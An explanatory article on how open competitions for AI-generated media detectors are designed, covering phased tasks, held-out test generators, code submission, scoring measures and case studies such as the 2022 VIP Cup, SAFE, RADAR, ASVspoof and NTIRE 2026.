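# How open competitions for AI safety tools are designed: phased tasks, unseen test generators and code submission

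## What is a competition for safety tools meant to find out?

In an open competition for AI safety tools, organisers set a task, publish the rules and score the programs that outside teams enter. Some of these tools identify AI-generated images, speech or text. Others find flaws in ordinary software before attackers do, or look for backdoors in AI models, which are behaviours that someone planted during training and that a secret trigger sets off. Most recent contests concern media. In these, a generator is a system that uses AI to produce or alter text, images, audio or video, and a detector is a tool that judges whether an item came from a generator.

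The organisers want to know whether a tool works on material its builder did not choose. Developers who test their own tools pick both the data and the measure of success, and even an honest developer tends to make choices that favour the tool. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this the "self-assessment trap". In a competition, the organisers score every entry in the same way on a set of items whose true answers only they know.

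### Organisers and entrants

Public bodies run some of these contests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, is running challenges on AI-written text and image watermarks and plans others on images and audio. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year contest for software that finds and patches security flaws automatically, with $8.5 million in prizes for the final round. In early 2026 the UK government funded a four-day Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Microsoft hosted and more than 350 people took part in. Facebook had earlier run a separate contest of the same name. Academic groups usually attach their contests to a conference. *Synthetic Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Nagano and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 IEEE Video and Image Processing Cup, which asked teams of undergraduates to tell synthetic images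 from real ones.

Organisers may want to recruit people, compare algorithms, find a new method or, in some cases, mainly gain publicity, according to *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024). Their aim affects the rules. A company that is hiring may leave all the tedious data preparation to the entrants to see who copes, while organisers who want to compare algorithms will ask for a single well-defined component.

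Entrants come for money, publications and practice. Most win nothing, and prizes seldom make up for the hours spent, but Escalante and colleagues also cite an analysis of Kaggle, a commercial data contest platform, which found that, all else equal, prize money raised participation more than any other factor. Academics care more about publications than money. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) lists participants as co-authors alongside the organisers. In that contest, 511 people registered and 20 teams submitted a valid final solution, so the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many working tools a contest compares.

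### One entry from registration to ranking

Suppose a university team enters its detector for AI-written text in NIST's 2026 text challenge. Under the evaluation plan from NIST (2026), the team registers and signs an agreement. It then receives a development set of short texts, each labeled by whether AI wrote it and scored by how believable human readers found it. The team may also use public data, within the law, as training data (the examples a detector learns from). It must finish all training and tuning before it submits.

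The team packs its finished program into a container, which holds the program and all the software it needs so that it runs the same way on another machine. NIST runs the container on its own servers, normally with the network switched off, on texts the team never sees. For each text, the detector must return a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that AI almost certainly wrote it, and a second number for the share of the public that would believe it. A dry run on sample data comes before two scored phases, and NIST ends with a report that gives the results by team name. The February plan put the scored phases between July and October 2026. The later schedule on NIST's *GenAI* page puts the dry run in September and October and gives no dates yet for either scored phase.

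In code submission, entrants send their program, and the organisers run it on test items the entrants never receive. In prediction submission, entrants receive the unlabelled test items and send back their answers. NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge*, now finished, used prediction submission. Entrants registered, accepted a data licence, downloaded the images or videos, ran their own systems and uploaded the output. Because entrants had the test items, NIST had to make them promise not to inspect the items by eye, which is hard to check.

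Many competitions also keep a leaderboard, a running table of scores, for which the organisers divide the test data. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which entrants see their scores on a public split while the contest runs, and their scores on a private split stay hidden until the end and decide the final ranking. Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to collect a written account of each leading method before revealing that ranking, since a team that has just learned it lost has little reason to write one.

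### Why a fixed public benchmark is not enough

If organisers published one labelled collection of real and fake items and let every developer report a score on it, they would spend less than on a competition, but developers could train on the test answers, deliberately or by accident. Hiding the answers only partly prevents this, because every score the organisers report reveals a little about the answers.

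An entrant with no detector can still beat chance on a fixed test by submitting many times and seeing each score. For example, on a test of 1,000 items with secret labels, the entrant could submit 100 files of coin-flip answers. By chance, some files will score slightly above 50% and some slightly below. The entrant reverses every answer in the files that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 files for each item. The combined file will score about 60% on those 1,000 items and 50% on any others.

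*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the general problem that, on ordinary leaderboards, the gap between the posted score and the true one can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. It proposes posting a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the previous best. For k submissions and n test items, the worst-case error is then of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), which barely grows with k.

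Honest entrants seem to do much less damage than this worst case. Blum and Hardt also examined the real submission files from one Kaggle contest and found little overfitting, which means fitting quirks of particular data that do not carry over to new data. Escalante and colleagues think the problem has largely disappeared since organisers began to pick winners on a separate, fresh test set. This supports using a private split, but that split must itself stay fresh. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

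A developer can also raise its score without learning any answers, by making many attempts and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes. The study counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. Because the scores are noisy, the highest would have overstated that variant's quality even if all 27 had been equally good.

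Another problem with benchmarks for detectors is that generators change. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six systems, without retraining them, on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 that users of the social network X had flagged, and on as many real images from the same years. RINE, a detector, caught 74.69% of the fakes from early 2023 and 39.34% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that can read images, fell from 82.15% to 62.22%. All six systems declined, but newer generators may not account for the whole drop, because the kinds of picture that people post and flag may also have changed.

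The systems wrongly marked about the same share of real images as fake throughout. A user would notice nothing wrong, because complaints about false alarms would not increase and the missed fakes would pass as real. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes the same unnoticed failure in a detector whose settings stay fixed while the generators change.

Cozzolino and colleagues judge that testing a detector on the generators it learned from gives far too optimistic a result. Organisers therefore test on held-out generators, whose output they keep out of the training data they release or name. A held-out generator is often also unseen, meaning that the entrant's detector did not train on its output, but this is not guaranteed when entrants may collect their own data. Gushchin and colleagues released training images from 20 open-source generators and kept commercial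 ones, such as Google's Nano Banana, for the later splits. One team trained on images from commercial services, including Nano Banana Pro, so its training data included output from a generator closely related to at least one held-out generator.

The age of a held-out generator also matters, because one from 2019 is an easy test for a detector trained on images from 2024. For this reason, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) objects to the common practice of testing on any generator absent from training. It favors a benchmark that orders 36 generators by release date, so that detectors train on older ones and are tested on newer ones.

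### How organisers score a detector

A detector usually gives each item a number and marks the item as fake if that number is above a set value, called the decision threshold. The true positive rate is the share of fakes it catches. The true negative rate is the share of real items it passes as real. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector of synthetic speech that caught 79% of the fakes and passed 95% of the real clips, for a balanced accuracy of (0.79 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.87.

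F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, the share of items marked fake that really are fake. It equals 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate) and is closer to the lower of the two. Precision depends on how common fakes are in the test, so F1 does too. The table applies the rates of 79% and 95% to two imaginary test sets.

| Measure | 1,000 fakes, 1,000 real | 100 fakes, 10,000 real |
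|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| True negative rate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Plain accuracy (share of all items judged correctly) | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |

In the right-hand column, the detector catches 79 fakes and wrongly flags 500 real clips as fake. Plain accuracy still rises because real clips make up nearly the whole set. A program that marked everything as real would score 0.99 on plain accuracy and 0.5 on balanced accuracy.

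AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item, so it needs no threshold. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real images score 0.6 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible fake-real pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect separation, and a value near 0 means that the detector scores nearly all real items above the fakes. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the detector correctly labels one fake and one real image, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. At 0.3, it correctly labels both fakes and one real image, for 0.75.

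Gushchin and colleagues preferred AUC to accuracy and F1 because they did not want to impose a threshold on the entrants' scores. But a detector can have a high AUC and still be useless at its chosen threshold. If every fake from a new generator scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every real image between 0.1 and 0.2, the AUC is a perfect 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses all the fakes. Cozzolino and colleagues name the choice of threshold as one of the main difficulties with unseen generators. NIST's media forensics challenge reported both AUC and the share of fakes caught at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms.

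Small differences in score mean little on a small test, whatever the measure. As a rule of thumb, Escalante and colleagues say organisers need at least 100/E test items, where E is the share of items the best entry is expected to get wrong. If E is 10%, organisers need 1,000 items, and the error bar on the winner's score is about one percentage point.

### The choices organisers make

The Video and Image Processing Cup of 2022 combined six design choices that recur, singly or together, in later contests:

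- An easier first phase lets entrants learn the task on generators they know.
- Held-out generators in the test data show how a detector copes with material unlike its training data.
- Code submission keeps the test items out of the entrants' hands.
- Limits on time and hardware rule out detectors too slow or too large to run under the contest's conditions.
- The scoring rule fixes how much each kind of error, and each phase, counts towards the ranking.
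- An invitation-only final puts the few best teams through one more test on new data.

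## Why do organisers begin with a simplified phase?

Some organisers simplify the first phase of a competition by leaving out one difficulty and adding it later. Some test first on generators that they name in advance and later on undisclosed ones. Some begin with unaltered files and add compression, noise or laundering in later tasks, to find out how much detectors depend on clean material. Laundering means changing a file to hide that it is synthetic. In speech contests, organisers may begin with one language and add others. Organisers may also offer an unranked public practice task so that entrants can check that their software runs.

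### Practice tasks that do not count

When entrants submit code, a program can fail on the organisers' machine for reasons unrelated to the quality of its detection method, and the entrant may not learn why. The SAFE audio challenge of 2025, a contest in detecting synthetic speech, ran every program in a private space that gave entrants no detailed error messages. Entrants whose programs crashed had to send the organisers a submission number and ask them to check the logs. The contest's sponsor, the Digital Safety Research Institute (2025) of UL Research Institutes, opened a practice task for troubleshooting five days before the competition began. The organisers also provided a sample model to copy, a small practice dataset and instructions for reproducing the whole submission process on the entrant's own computer.

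The Digital Safety Research Institute did much the same in a later contest on edited images, held alongside a computer vision conference in 2026. It published the data for a first pilot task and told entrants that pilot scores would not count towards the rankings. Because the data were public, pilot scores are weak evidence of a detector's quality.

A pilot task lets teams find faults in how their submissions run without affecting their ranking. The Digital Safety Research Institute's template, *Example Submission for the SAFE*, sets out what entrants had to get right before accuracy mattered. Each team had to build a container holding a small web service that receives an image and returns the logarithms of the probabilities that it is natural, fully synthesised, locally synthesised or locally edited by other means, such as pasting in part of another picture. The service could also return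 a mask marking the altered pixels. The container had no internet access while it ran, so a program that downloaded its model on starting up would fail.

Such help probably matters most to newcomers. According to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026), the university's own team won every task in the contest on edited images. The team's laboratory, ISPL, had led the audio contest the year before.

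### Known generators first: the Video and Image Processing Cup

The open competition of the 2022 Video and Image Processing Cup had two parts. The organisers, the University Federico II of Naples and NVIDIA (2022), designed Part 1 to give teams "a simplified version of the problem at hand". They named five generators in advance, supplied training images from each and used the same five to make the fakes in test set 1. For Part 2, they made the fakes in test set 2 with five other generators, which they did not name.

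| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Named in advance | Undisclosed |
| Fake images (500 from each generator) | StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3, GLIDE, Taming Transformers, gated convolution | BigGAN, Guided Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, DALL-E mini, LaMa |
| Real images (625 from each collection) | FFHQ, ImageNet, COCO, LSUN | FFHQ, COCO, VISION, RAISE |
| Total | 2,500 fake, 2,500 real | 2,500 fake, 2,500 real |

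StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and BigGAN are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. GLIDE, Guided Diffusion and Latent Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Gated convolution and LaMa fill in part of a real photograph, so the rest remains genuine.

The organisers cropped every test image at random, resized it to 200 by 200 pixels and compressed it, as a social network might. They gave the teams scripts to process their training images the same way. Cozzolino and colleagues explain that using one size also prevented detectors from recognising some generators' images by size alone, because those generators only produce images of certain sizes.

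For about the first month, teams saw scores only on the known generators. The organisers released the training data on 25 July and published two rankings in August, both on test set 1 only. On 27 August they published scores on both test sets for the three submissions teams had made by then. The last deadline was 5 September, so teams had nine days to react after first seeing how their detectors did on undisclosed generators.

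Cozzolino and colleagues report 82 registrations, 26 teams on the official registration system and 13 teams with at least one valid submission. The fall from 82 to 26 mainly reflects people grouping into teams, because the 82 were individual students, tutors and advisers who had joined the contest's online forum. But half the registered teams never submitted a working program, even though the first test used generators they could train on.

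The organisers' final results for the three leading teams follow. Each test set has equal numbers of real and fake images, so the accuracies also give the number of mistakes per 5,000 images.

| Team | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Mistakes, set 1 | Mistakes, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron | 96.04% | 83.00% | 198 | 850 |
| FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg | 87.14% | 81.74% | 643 | 913 |
| Sherlock | 87.70% | 77.52% | 615 | 1,124 |

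Megatron, a team from Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, led on both sets but made more than four times as many mistakes on the set from undisclosed generators. Its lead over FAU shrank from almost nine points to just over one. Sherlock, from the same university, was about half a point ahead of FAU on the known generators, which is close to a tie on 5,000 images, but more than four points behind on the undisclosed ones.

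Sherlock trained only on images from the five named generators, FAU added images from DALL·E and VQGAN, and Megatron added eight further generators. Training on extra generators went with higher scores on test set 2 but not with a smaller drop, since Megatron's score dropped the most. Three teams are too few to separate the effect of training data from that of the detectors' design.

Most teams found even the simplified version hard, and only four of the 13 scored above 70% on test set 1. Cozzolino and colleagues attribute this to the mix of fully synthetic and partly altered images. The leading detectors did worst on the partly altered images in both test sets.

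The same study plots every submitted program's accuracy on test set 1 against its accuracy on test set 2 and finds a strong correlation: programs that did well on known generators also tended to do well on undisclosed ones. This suggests that an easy phase can reliably identify weak entries. It is less useful for choosing between strong ones, because the programs vary so much in quality that the correlation can be strong even if the leaders change places, as FAU and Sherlock did.

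The fall in accuracy between the two test sets also has more than one possible cause, because the organisers replaced two of the four collections of real photographs as well as all the generators. A detector that had never seen photographs from VISION or RAISE might have flagged more of them as fake, which would lower its accuracy on test set 2 even if it caught just as many fakes.

### Unaltered files first: the SAFE audio challenge

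The organisers of the SAFE audio challenge kept the real clips and the generators the same across three tasks and changed only how they processed the fake clips. In Task 1, they used unprocessed output from 13 text-to-speech systems, with 200 clips from each, and 4,200 real clips in several languages from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls, old radio recordings and digitised cassettes. In Task 2, they put the fakes through 18 kinds of ordinary processing, such as MP3 compression, resampling, added noise and changes of pitch. In Task 3, they laundered the fakes by adding recorded car noise, adding reverberation, playing the clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again, or doing all three. They chose these methods because they did the most to hide fakes from the organisers' own benchmark detectors.

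The organisers opened Task 1 on 3 March 2025, Task 2 on 3 April and Task 3 on 14 April.

A simplified first task needs to be hard enough to separate good entries from weak ones but easy enough for teams to get started. Trapeznikov and colleagues set the difficulty using two existing detectors from a DARPA research programme on media forensics, adjusting Task 1 until each reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83. They wanted to leave room for better designs while still letting teams make progress with little feedback.

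Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions across the three tasks in the first round. A team from the University of Michigan, ISSF, joined in the second round, and the top scores did not change. The table gives balanced accuracy at the end of the second round.

| Team | Task 1: unaltered | Task 2: processed | Task 3: laundered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISPL | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Viper-Purdue | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
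| ISSF | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Anon_Peking | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| JAIST-HIS | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DMF | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Only ISPL beat the 0.83 that the two older detectors had reached on Task 1, so the task was much harder for newcomers than the organisers' calibration suggested. ISPL's first submission scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, and no team's first entry reached 0.65. The older detectors had an advantage because the organisers took those detectors' scores into account when choosing the test material, while the entrants started with no examples of it beyond the practice data.

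ISPL's results come closest to isolating the effect of processing and laundering. It caught 79% of the fakes in Task 1, 67% in Task 2 and 39% in Task 3. Its accuracy on real clips, which were the same in every task, barely changed (95%, 93% and 92%), so almost all of the fall in its score came from missing more fakes.

The other teams' falls are harder to interpret. Viper-Purdue, from Purdue University, correctly identified 80% of the real clips in Task 1, 90% in Task 2 and 50% in Task 3. One detector with one threshold would give the same answers on the same clips each time, so the team must have submitted different programs or settings for different tasks. Its fall from 0.77 to 0.55 therefore reflects both the laundering and the team's own changes.

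Half the teams in the table scored higher on processed fakes than on unaltered ones, although the organisers had meant Task 2 to be harder. Some processing made fakes easier to catch. ISPL's balanced accuracy rose to 0.92 on fakes processed with Encodec and 0.95 on those processed with FocalCodec. Both are neural codecs, which are compression programs built from neural networks. Trapeznikov and colleagues think accuracy rose because the codecs resemble the part of a speech generator that produces the final sound. The organisers ran only the fakes through the codecs, so only fakes carried the codecs' traces. If real clips had gone through them too, as can happen in a phone or messaging app, detectors might well have flagged those as fake.

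Random noise cut ISPL's score to 0.70 and Viper-Purdue's to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Among the laundering methods, playing a clip aloud and recording it again cut ISPL's score to 0.62, and also adding car noise and reverberation cut it to 0.58. Re-recording is slow, so it would not suit someone producing fakes in bulk, but someone with a single clip could do it with a speaker and a microphone.

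### One language first: the RADAR Challenge

The RADAR Challenge 2026, hosted by the Asia-Pacific Signal and Information Processing Association (APSIPA), was also on synthetic speech. It began with English and then added other languages. The development phase had 44,034 English clips, and the evaluation phase had 102,726 clips in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *RADAR Challenge 2026*). Before the evaluation, the organisers told entrants to expect four languages but did not mention the regional varieties.

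Unlike the SAFE organisers, they had teams submit predictions, and they ranked the teams by equal error rate. An equal error rate of 5% means that, at the threshold where the two error rates match, a detector misses 5% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

APSIPA's *Robust Audio Deepfake Recognition under Media Transformations* (2026) states that the development phase was for checking systems and learning the procedure, and that its results would not affect the final ranking. The top three teams in that phase received only honorary mentions and certificates. Leaving the results out of the ranking made sense because the organisers had built the English clips from a public dataset, so a dishonest entrant could in principle have looked up many of the answers.

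The development phase still decided which teams could continue. A team's last submission in that phase had to beat a baseline, a freely available detector that the organisers used without retraining. The detector had been trained on fake speech collected for a 2019 contest, and its equal error rate on the English clips was 37.71%, so it was easy to beat. More than 60 teams registered, 33 submitted results in the development phase, 25 beat the baseline and about 20 submitted results in the evaluation phase.

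An entry requirement based on one language can exclude teams that would do well in the main evaluation. In RADAR, a team whose detector was excellent for Mandarin or Vietnamese but poor for English could have failed to qualify, even though about two-thirds of the evaluation clips were not in English. RADAR's low qualifying threshold made this unlikely, but a higher one would have made it a serious risk.

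The ranking changed a lot between phases. Team A (the organisers do not name the teams) had by far the lowest error in the English phase, at 1.27%, but came second in the evaluation with 5.67%. Team C rose from third to first, with its error increasing only from 4.63% to 5.10%. Team J rose from tenth to third, and its error halved from 16.03% to 8.04%, even though the evaluation material was meant to be harder.

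Team J may have changed its detector between the phases. The organisers released the correct answers for the English clips on 13 April, a week before they sent out the evaluation clips. Entrants could not train on the English clips, but they could study their mistakes on them. Team J's detector might also have suited the new material better from the start. Luong and colleagues did not yet have the teams' descriptions of their systems and could not say which explanation was right.

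The organisers also could not say how much of any team's drop in score came from the change of language, because other things changed in the evaluation phase too. They used ten speech generators instead of the six used in development, and took the real speech from other collections. They also added new kinds of damage, such as telephone-quality sound and gaps like those in a poor internet call, and made some existing kinds harsher. Separate scores for the English clips, about a third of the evaluation set, would help. The gap between a team's development score and its score on these clips would reflect the new generators, sources and processing. The gap between English and the other languages would show the effect of language, though imperfectly, because the mix of generators also differs between languages. Luong and colleagues plan a more detailed analysis of this kind.

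### What an easy phase gains and what it can distort

Organisers hope that an easy start will draw more people in. All of these contests had one, so their entry figures cannot show how many teams it attracted. Its effect seems to have limits, since half the teams registered for the Video and Image Processing Cup and nearly half of those registered for RADAR never submitted anything. Many teams therefore gave up before the easy phase could help them much. Teams that did submit got a result for their work, even the RADAR teams that did not qualify for the evaluation. The undergraduates in the 2022 cup could also compare their scores on a problem they had training data for.

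An easy phase is more clearly useful as a point of comparison. If the 2022 organisers had published only Megatron's 83.00% on undisclosed generators, readers could not have told whether the detector was mediocre or the test was hard. Because the organisers also published its 96.04% on known generators, readers can see that the detector worked well on familiar material and scored 13 points lower on the undisclosed ones.

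To make this comparison reliable, organisers have to run the same program on both test sets and should change only one thing between them. The 2022 organisers ran each program on both test sets but changed some of the real photographs along with the generators. The SAFE organisers changed only the fakes but let teams enter a different program for each task. Organisers who use code submission could combine the two approaches with little extra work. They already have every team's program, so they could run each team's final entry on every test set, including the easy one, and publish all the scores.

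The main risk of a simplified phase is that entrants tune their detectors to the easy case. In the 2022 cup, teams saw only their scores on known generators for the first month, and the ranking formula gave those generators more weight, so teams had an incentive to focus on them. Scores on the known and undisclosed generators were strongly correlated, which suggests that this did little harm overall. Still, Sherlock, which had trained only on the known generators, did worst of the finalists on the undisclosed ones.

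The SAFE audio results show a more direct sign of tuning. During the contest, entrants could see scores for only seven of the 13 speech generators. In Task 1, ISPL's balanced accuracy averaged 0.91 on those seven and about 0.82 on the other six. Trapeznikov and colleagues expected such a gap because teams could improve through repeated submissions, and they judged that the difference across teams was not drastic. Tuning may not explain the whole gap, since two of the six, Zonos and Edge, were among the newer systems that the organisers found hardest to detect and might have been difficult even if ISPL had seen its scores on them.

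ISPL's score rose from 0.52 to 0.87 over the contest, while the organisers were scoring its entries on the kind of material it would finally face. A newsroom or bank that installs a detector usually gets no such feedback, because nobody tells it which of the clips it receives are fake. Trapeznikov and colleagues make this point, and they treat the low first scores as a sign that current detectors generalise poorly. First entries also include bugs and quick trials, so 0.52 probably understates how well a detector would work for a user. But 0.87 is probably too high, even for unaltered speech, the easiest material in the contest.

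RADAR does not count the first phase, which removes much of the reward for tuning to it. If the organisers had stopped after the English phase, Team A would have won by more than three percentage points, with an error rate less than a third of Team C's. On the new languages, generators and recordings, Team C did slightly better than Team A.

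## Where do the hidden test generators come from?

To test detectors on unseen generators, organisers need fakes that entrants cannot study in advance. Most organisers make these fakes themselves, with generators they leave out of the training data. Others ask outside contributors for them, or let some entrants make fakes for other entrants to detect. Organisers must also make sure that real and fake items do not differ in some irrelevant way, such as file size. Otherwise a detector could score well without recognising any generator.

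### Known and unknown generators in ASVspoof

According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial speech detector, the ASVspoof contests in detecting fake speech established the practice of training on some generators and testing on others. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, software that recognises people by their voices and that a cloned voice may fool. Before the first contest in 2015, most researchers trained and tested their detectors on fakes made by the same method. In *ASVspoof 2015*, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) objected that this exaggerates performance, because nobody knows in advance which method an attacker will use.

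In one competition, the fakes came from ten generators. Five supplied fakes for both the training data and the test, and the other five were used only in the test. Across the sixteen teams that submitted answers, the equal error rate averaged 3.3% on the known generators and 9.3% on the unknown ones.

Team D would have won on the known generators alone, where its error of 0.003% was the lowest, but its error on the unknown ones was 5.2%. Team A came tenth on the known generators, with 0.4%, but won the contest because it had the lowest error on the unknown ones, 2.0%.

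Much of the gap in error rates between known and unknown generators may come from a single generator. Eight of the ten generators, including four of the five unknown ones, used the same vocoder, the component that turns a description of a voice into sound. Those four therefore shared a part with the training fakes. The fifth unknown generator, the open-source program MaryTTS, used no vocoder. Wu and colleagues report error rates approaching 50% on fakes such as those from MaryTTS, little better than guessing. A detector that guessed on MaryTTS and made no mistakes on the other four would average 10% on the unknown generators, close to the teams' 9.3%.

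*Spooftral* (2026) explains that the organisers of the 2019 edition tested detectors on 11 new generators and two that used the same algorithms as training generators but had learned from different recordings. Researchers can use those two to check whether a detector recognises an algorithm or only the recordings behind it.

The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, attracted 53 teams in 2024. It had eight kinds of fake for training, eight others for development (checking and tuning a detector before the test) and 16 others for the test. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe how outside contributors made them:

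1. The organisers divided a large collection of audiobook recordings by volunteers into three parts.
2. One group of contributors built speech generators from the first part, and the organisers trained trial detectors on the output.
3. A second group built generators from the second part, ran cloned voices past the trial detectors and tuned the generators accordingly.
4. The second group's tuned generators cloned speakers from the third part, which produced the development and test fakes.

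Seven of the 16 kinds of test fake also went through filters that aim to fool detectors, speaker verification software or both.

At least seven of the 16 test generators build directly on a generator from the development set, for example by adding a filter or a new vocoder, so they were not wholly new to the teams. Teams that entered under the stricter rules could not train on the development set, but they could use it to tune their detectors.

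The contest reused MaryTTS, a speech generator that had fooled many detectors in the first contest nine years earlier. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5* that, among teams restricted to the contest's own training data, MaryTTS fakes were the hardest to detect and those from two modern voice-cloning systems were the easiest. All eight kinds of training fake came from neural networks, whereas MaryTTS joins pieces of recorded speech. Organisers who reserve only the newest generators for the test can therefore miss a weakness, because an old generator's fakes can differ more from the training data than a new one's.

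To test detectors beyond the held-out fakes, Wang and colleagues also asked the five leading teams from the less restricted category to run theirs on 6,000 clips from each of several other collections, and four agreed. The four detectors had equal error rates between 3.3% and 4.3% on clips from ASVspoof 5. On clips from earlier ASVspoof contests and a collection of celebrity and politician recordings from the internet, every rate but one was above 10%, and the highest was 26.6%.

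Newer generators cannot explain this, because the four detectors had error rates between 10.4% and 12.3% even on the 2015 fakes. The 2015 winner averaged a 1.2% error rate on that year's full test after training on that year's data. The older contests used different real speech, recorded in a studio, so a change in the real clips is one likely cause. ASVspoof 5 changed the generators between training and test but took all its speech from one audiobook collection.

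### Building the splits: the NTIRE 2026 challenge

In the NTIRE 2026 challenge on AI-generated images, the organisers used 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The 20 in the training data were all open-source and included several versions of Stable Diffusion. Gushchin and colleagues reserved most of the best open models and all the commercial ones for later splits. They also applied transformations such as blur, noise and compression, and made these harder from stage to stage. The table counts the entries they list for each split.

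| Split | Images | Generators | Commercial generators | Types of transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | about 277,000 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Validation | 10,000 | 9 | 2 | 19 |
| Hard validation | 2,500 | 7 | 2 | 19 |
| Public test | 2,500 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Private test | 2,500 | 10 | 5 | 24 |

The organisers transformed half of the images in the validation and test splits, applying one to five transformations in a row to each, at random strengths. For training, they gave entrants a program with 12 simple transformations, such as blur, noise and ordinary JPEG compression. Later splits added compression by neural networks, repeated compression in different formats, and attacks that erase watermarks, the hidden signals that some companies put in AI-generated images. The organisers tested transformations on their own detectors to find the most damaging ones.

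Five of the private test's ten generators also appear in the public test, and a sixth appears in the hard validation split. Only four are new: Kandinsky 5, Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 1.5 and a variant of FLUX.1. The private test has only two types of transformation that the public test lacks.

The nine teams in the published results had the following AUC scores. The organisers ranked the teams by the average of the two columns for transformed images.

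| Team | Private test, unaltered | Public test, transformed | Private test, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.9969 | 0.9738 | 0.9707 |
| Ant International | 0.9971 | 0.9731 | 0.9711 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.9809 | 0.9215 | 0.9286 |
| INTSIG | 0.9895 | 0.9090 | 0.9171 |
| vincentlc | 0.9557 | 0.8633 | 0.8828 |
| UESTC | 0.9764 | 0.8558 | 0.8800 |
| Reagvis Labs | 0.9481 | 0.8474 | 0.8733 |
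| PSU | 0.9322 | 0.8334 | 0.8483 |
| Shallow Real | 0.9951 | 0.8302 | 0.8370 |

MICV beat Ant International by 0.0002 on average. With about 2,500 transformed images in the two tests together, that is a tie.

Seven of the nine teams did better on the private test than on the public one, so the new generators and transformations did not make it harder overall. This is weak evidence about the four new generators, because the results do not break the scores down by generator and the private test has only about 1,250 fakes, or roughly 125 from each generator if the organisers divided them evenly.

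Transformations such as compression and blurring separated the teams far more than held-out generators did. On the unaltered images of the private test, which included fakes from unfamiliar generators, every team had an AUC of at least 0.93. Shallow Real came third on these images, with 0.9951, but last on the transformed ones.

The results contain no scores for the same programs on the 20 training generators, so they do not show how much accuracy fell on the held-out generators. The 2022 Video and Image Processing Cup provided that comparison.

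### Removing giveaways

Suppose all the real images in a test come from photo-sharing sites, in many shapes and sizes, while all the fakes are uncompressed squares. A program that labelled every square image fake would score high, whichever generators the organisers had held out. Researchers often call such a clue a shortcut. It makes a detector look better than it is, and a detector trained on images with the same clue may learn to rely on it.

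Gushchin and colleagues drew the real images from three large collections of web pictures and discarded about 90% of some 12 million candidates, removing small images, near-duplicates and low-quality ones. For each real image they kept, one AI model wrote a detailed caption and another shortened it into a prompt, which the generators used to make fakes. A real image of a dog on a beach therefore had fake counterparts with the same subject, so a detector could not learn that dogs are usually real.

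The organisers also matched the fakes to the real images in resolution, aspect ratio and JPEG compression strength. In the training data, each real image has one to three fake counterparts. In the validation and test splits, the organisers kept only one image from each group, because entrants could otherwise have compared a real photograph with its fake.

The organisers of one image competition transformed real and fake images in the same way. The SAFE audio organisers processed only the fakes, and the winning team found those compressed with Encodec easy to detect. The ASVspoof 5 organisers ran both real and fake clips through Encodec, and it became the hardest type of compression for entrants. The real speech then carried traces much like those a speech generator leaves. Some entrants asked what should count as fake speech, and Wang and colleagues agree that the definition needs discussion.

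Silence is a subtler clue in speech. If generators leave shorter or cleaner pauses than human speakers do, a detector can judge a clip by its pauses and ignore the voice. For this reason, the organisers of ASVspoof 2021 also prepared hidden test subsets with the non-speech segments cut out, as *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) describes. The ASVspoof 5 organisers trimmed the non-speech parts from the start and end of every test clip, so a detector that had learned to rely on those parts in training could not use them in the test.

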